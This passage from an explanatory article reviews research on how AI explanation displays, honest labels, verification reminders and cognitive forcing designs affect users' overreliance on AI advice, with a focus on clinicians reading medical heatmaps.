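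Text systems can also link to the source passage so that readers can check the claim. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), one experiment with language models found that explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less overreliance.

The last option is to show only the prediction. User studies lend this some support, since heatmaps added very little to accuracy. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue for having experts verify and certify a system's outputs instead of explaining them to users. They compare this with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors prescribe based on clinical testing although nobody fully understands how it works. But a clinician has to decide about one patient, and certification describes performance across many. Removing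 the display also removes the chance to notice that a model used a text label or a chest drain. A hospital could keep that chance by showing the maps to auditors but not to clinicians.

### Honest labels

A label could correct some false beliefs a display encourages. One radiologist in the interview study found the heatmap reassuring "because I can see what it saw". An accurate label for a raw attention display might read: "Colour shows where one part of the model directed its attention. It does not show evidence for or against the diagnosis." If the display had failed a deletion test, the label would also need to state that removing the coloured words changes the result no more than removing random ones, and a developer reluctant to include that would have a good reason to drop the display.

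No published trial seems to have tested such a label on an attention map or a medical heatmap. The closest evidence comes from general warnings. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered questions on two tasks alone, then received advice from GPT-4o, about half of which was bad. The table covers questions from a law school admission test where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

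| What people saw | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 44% |
| Advice with a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| Advice with uncertain words coloured red or pink | 52% | 62% |

The reminder significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice. Colouring the uncertain words made people reject more of both good and bad advice, and their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones. On the second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, neither the reminder nor the colouring significantly improved the balance. Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing a reminder that never changes.

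Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found that the placement of a disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them, and that some took it as a sign of honesty. This is weak evidence, because there were only 52 participants and the ratings can't have measured influence very well. Participants who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for those who saw a banner at the top. More worryingly, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

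### Displays designed to prompt doubt

Other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make the user do something before accepting the advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), requiring people to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating. However, *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing designs made overreliance worse.

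The most relevant test in medicine compared a "judicial" display, which presents evidence for and against a diagnosis, with a single prediction. Ud Din and colleagues report that the judicial display improved accuracy and better matched clinicians' trust to the AI's reliability, but the study had only ten clinicians. Raw attention couldn't supply such a display because it has no negative weights.

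Marai and colleagues present a design for cancer treatment that needs no interaction. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon shows how much patient data supports the model's recommendation, and a second prediction, based on the most similar patients, appears beside the first to make the clinician pause. They offer the design as an example for future research and do not report testing whether it works. A hospital already running a user trial could add a group for a design like this at modest extra cost, to learn whether prompting doubt makes clinicians reject bad advice specifically or advice in general.
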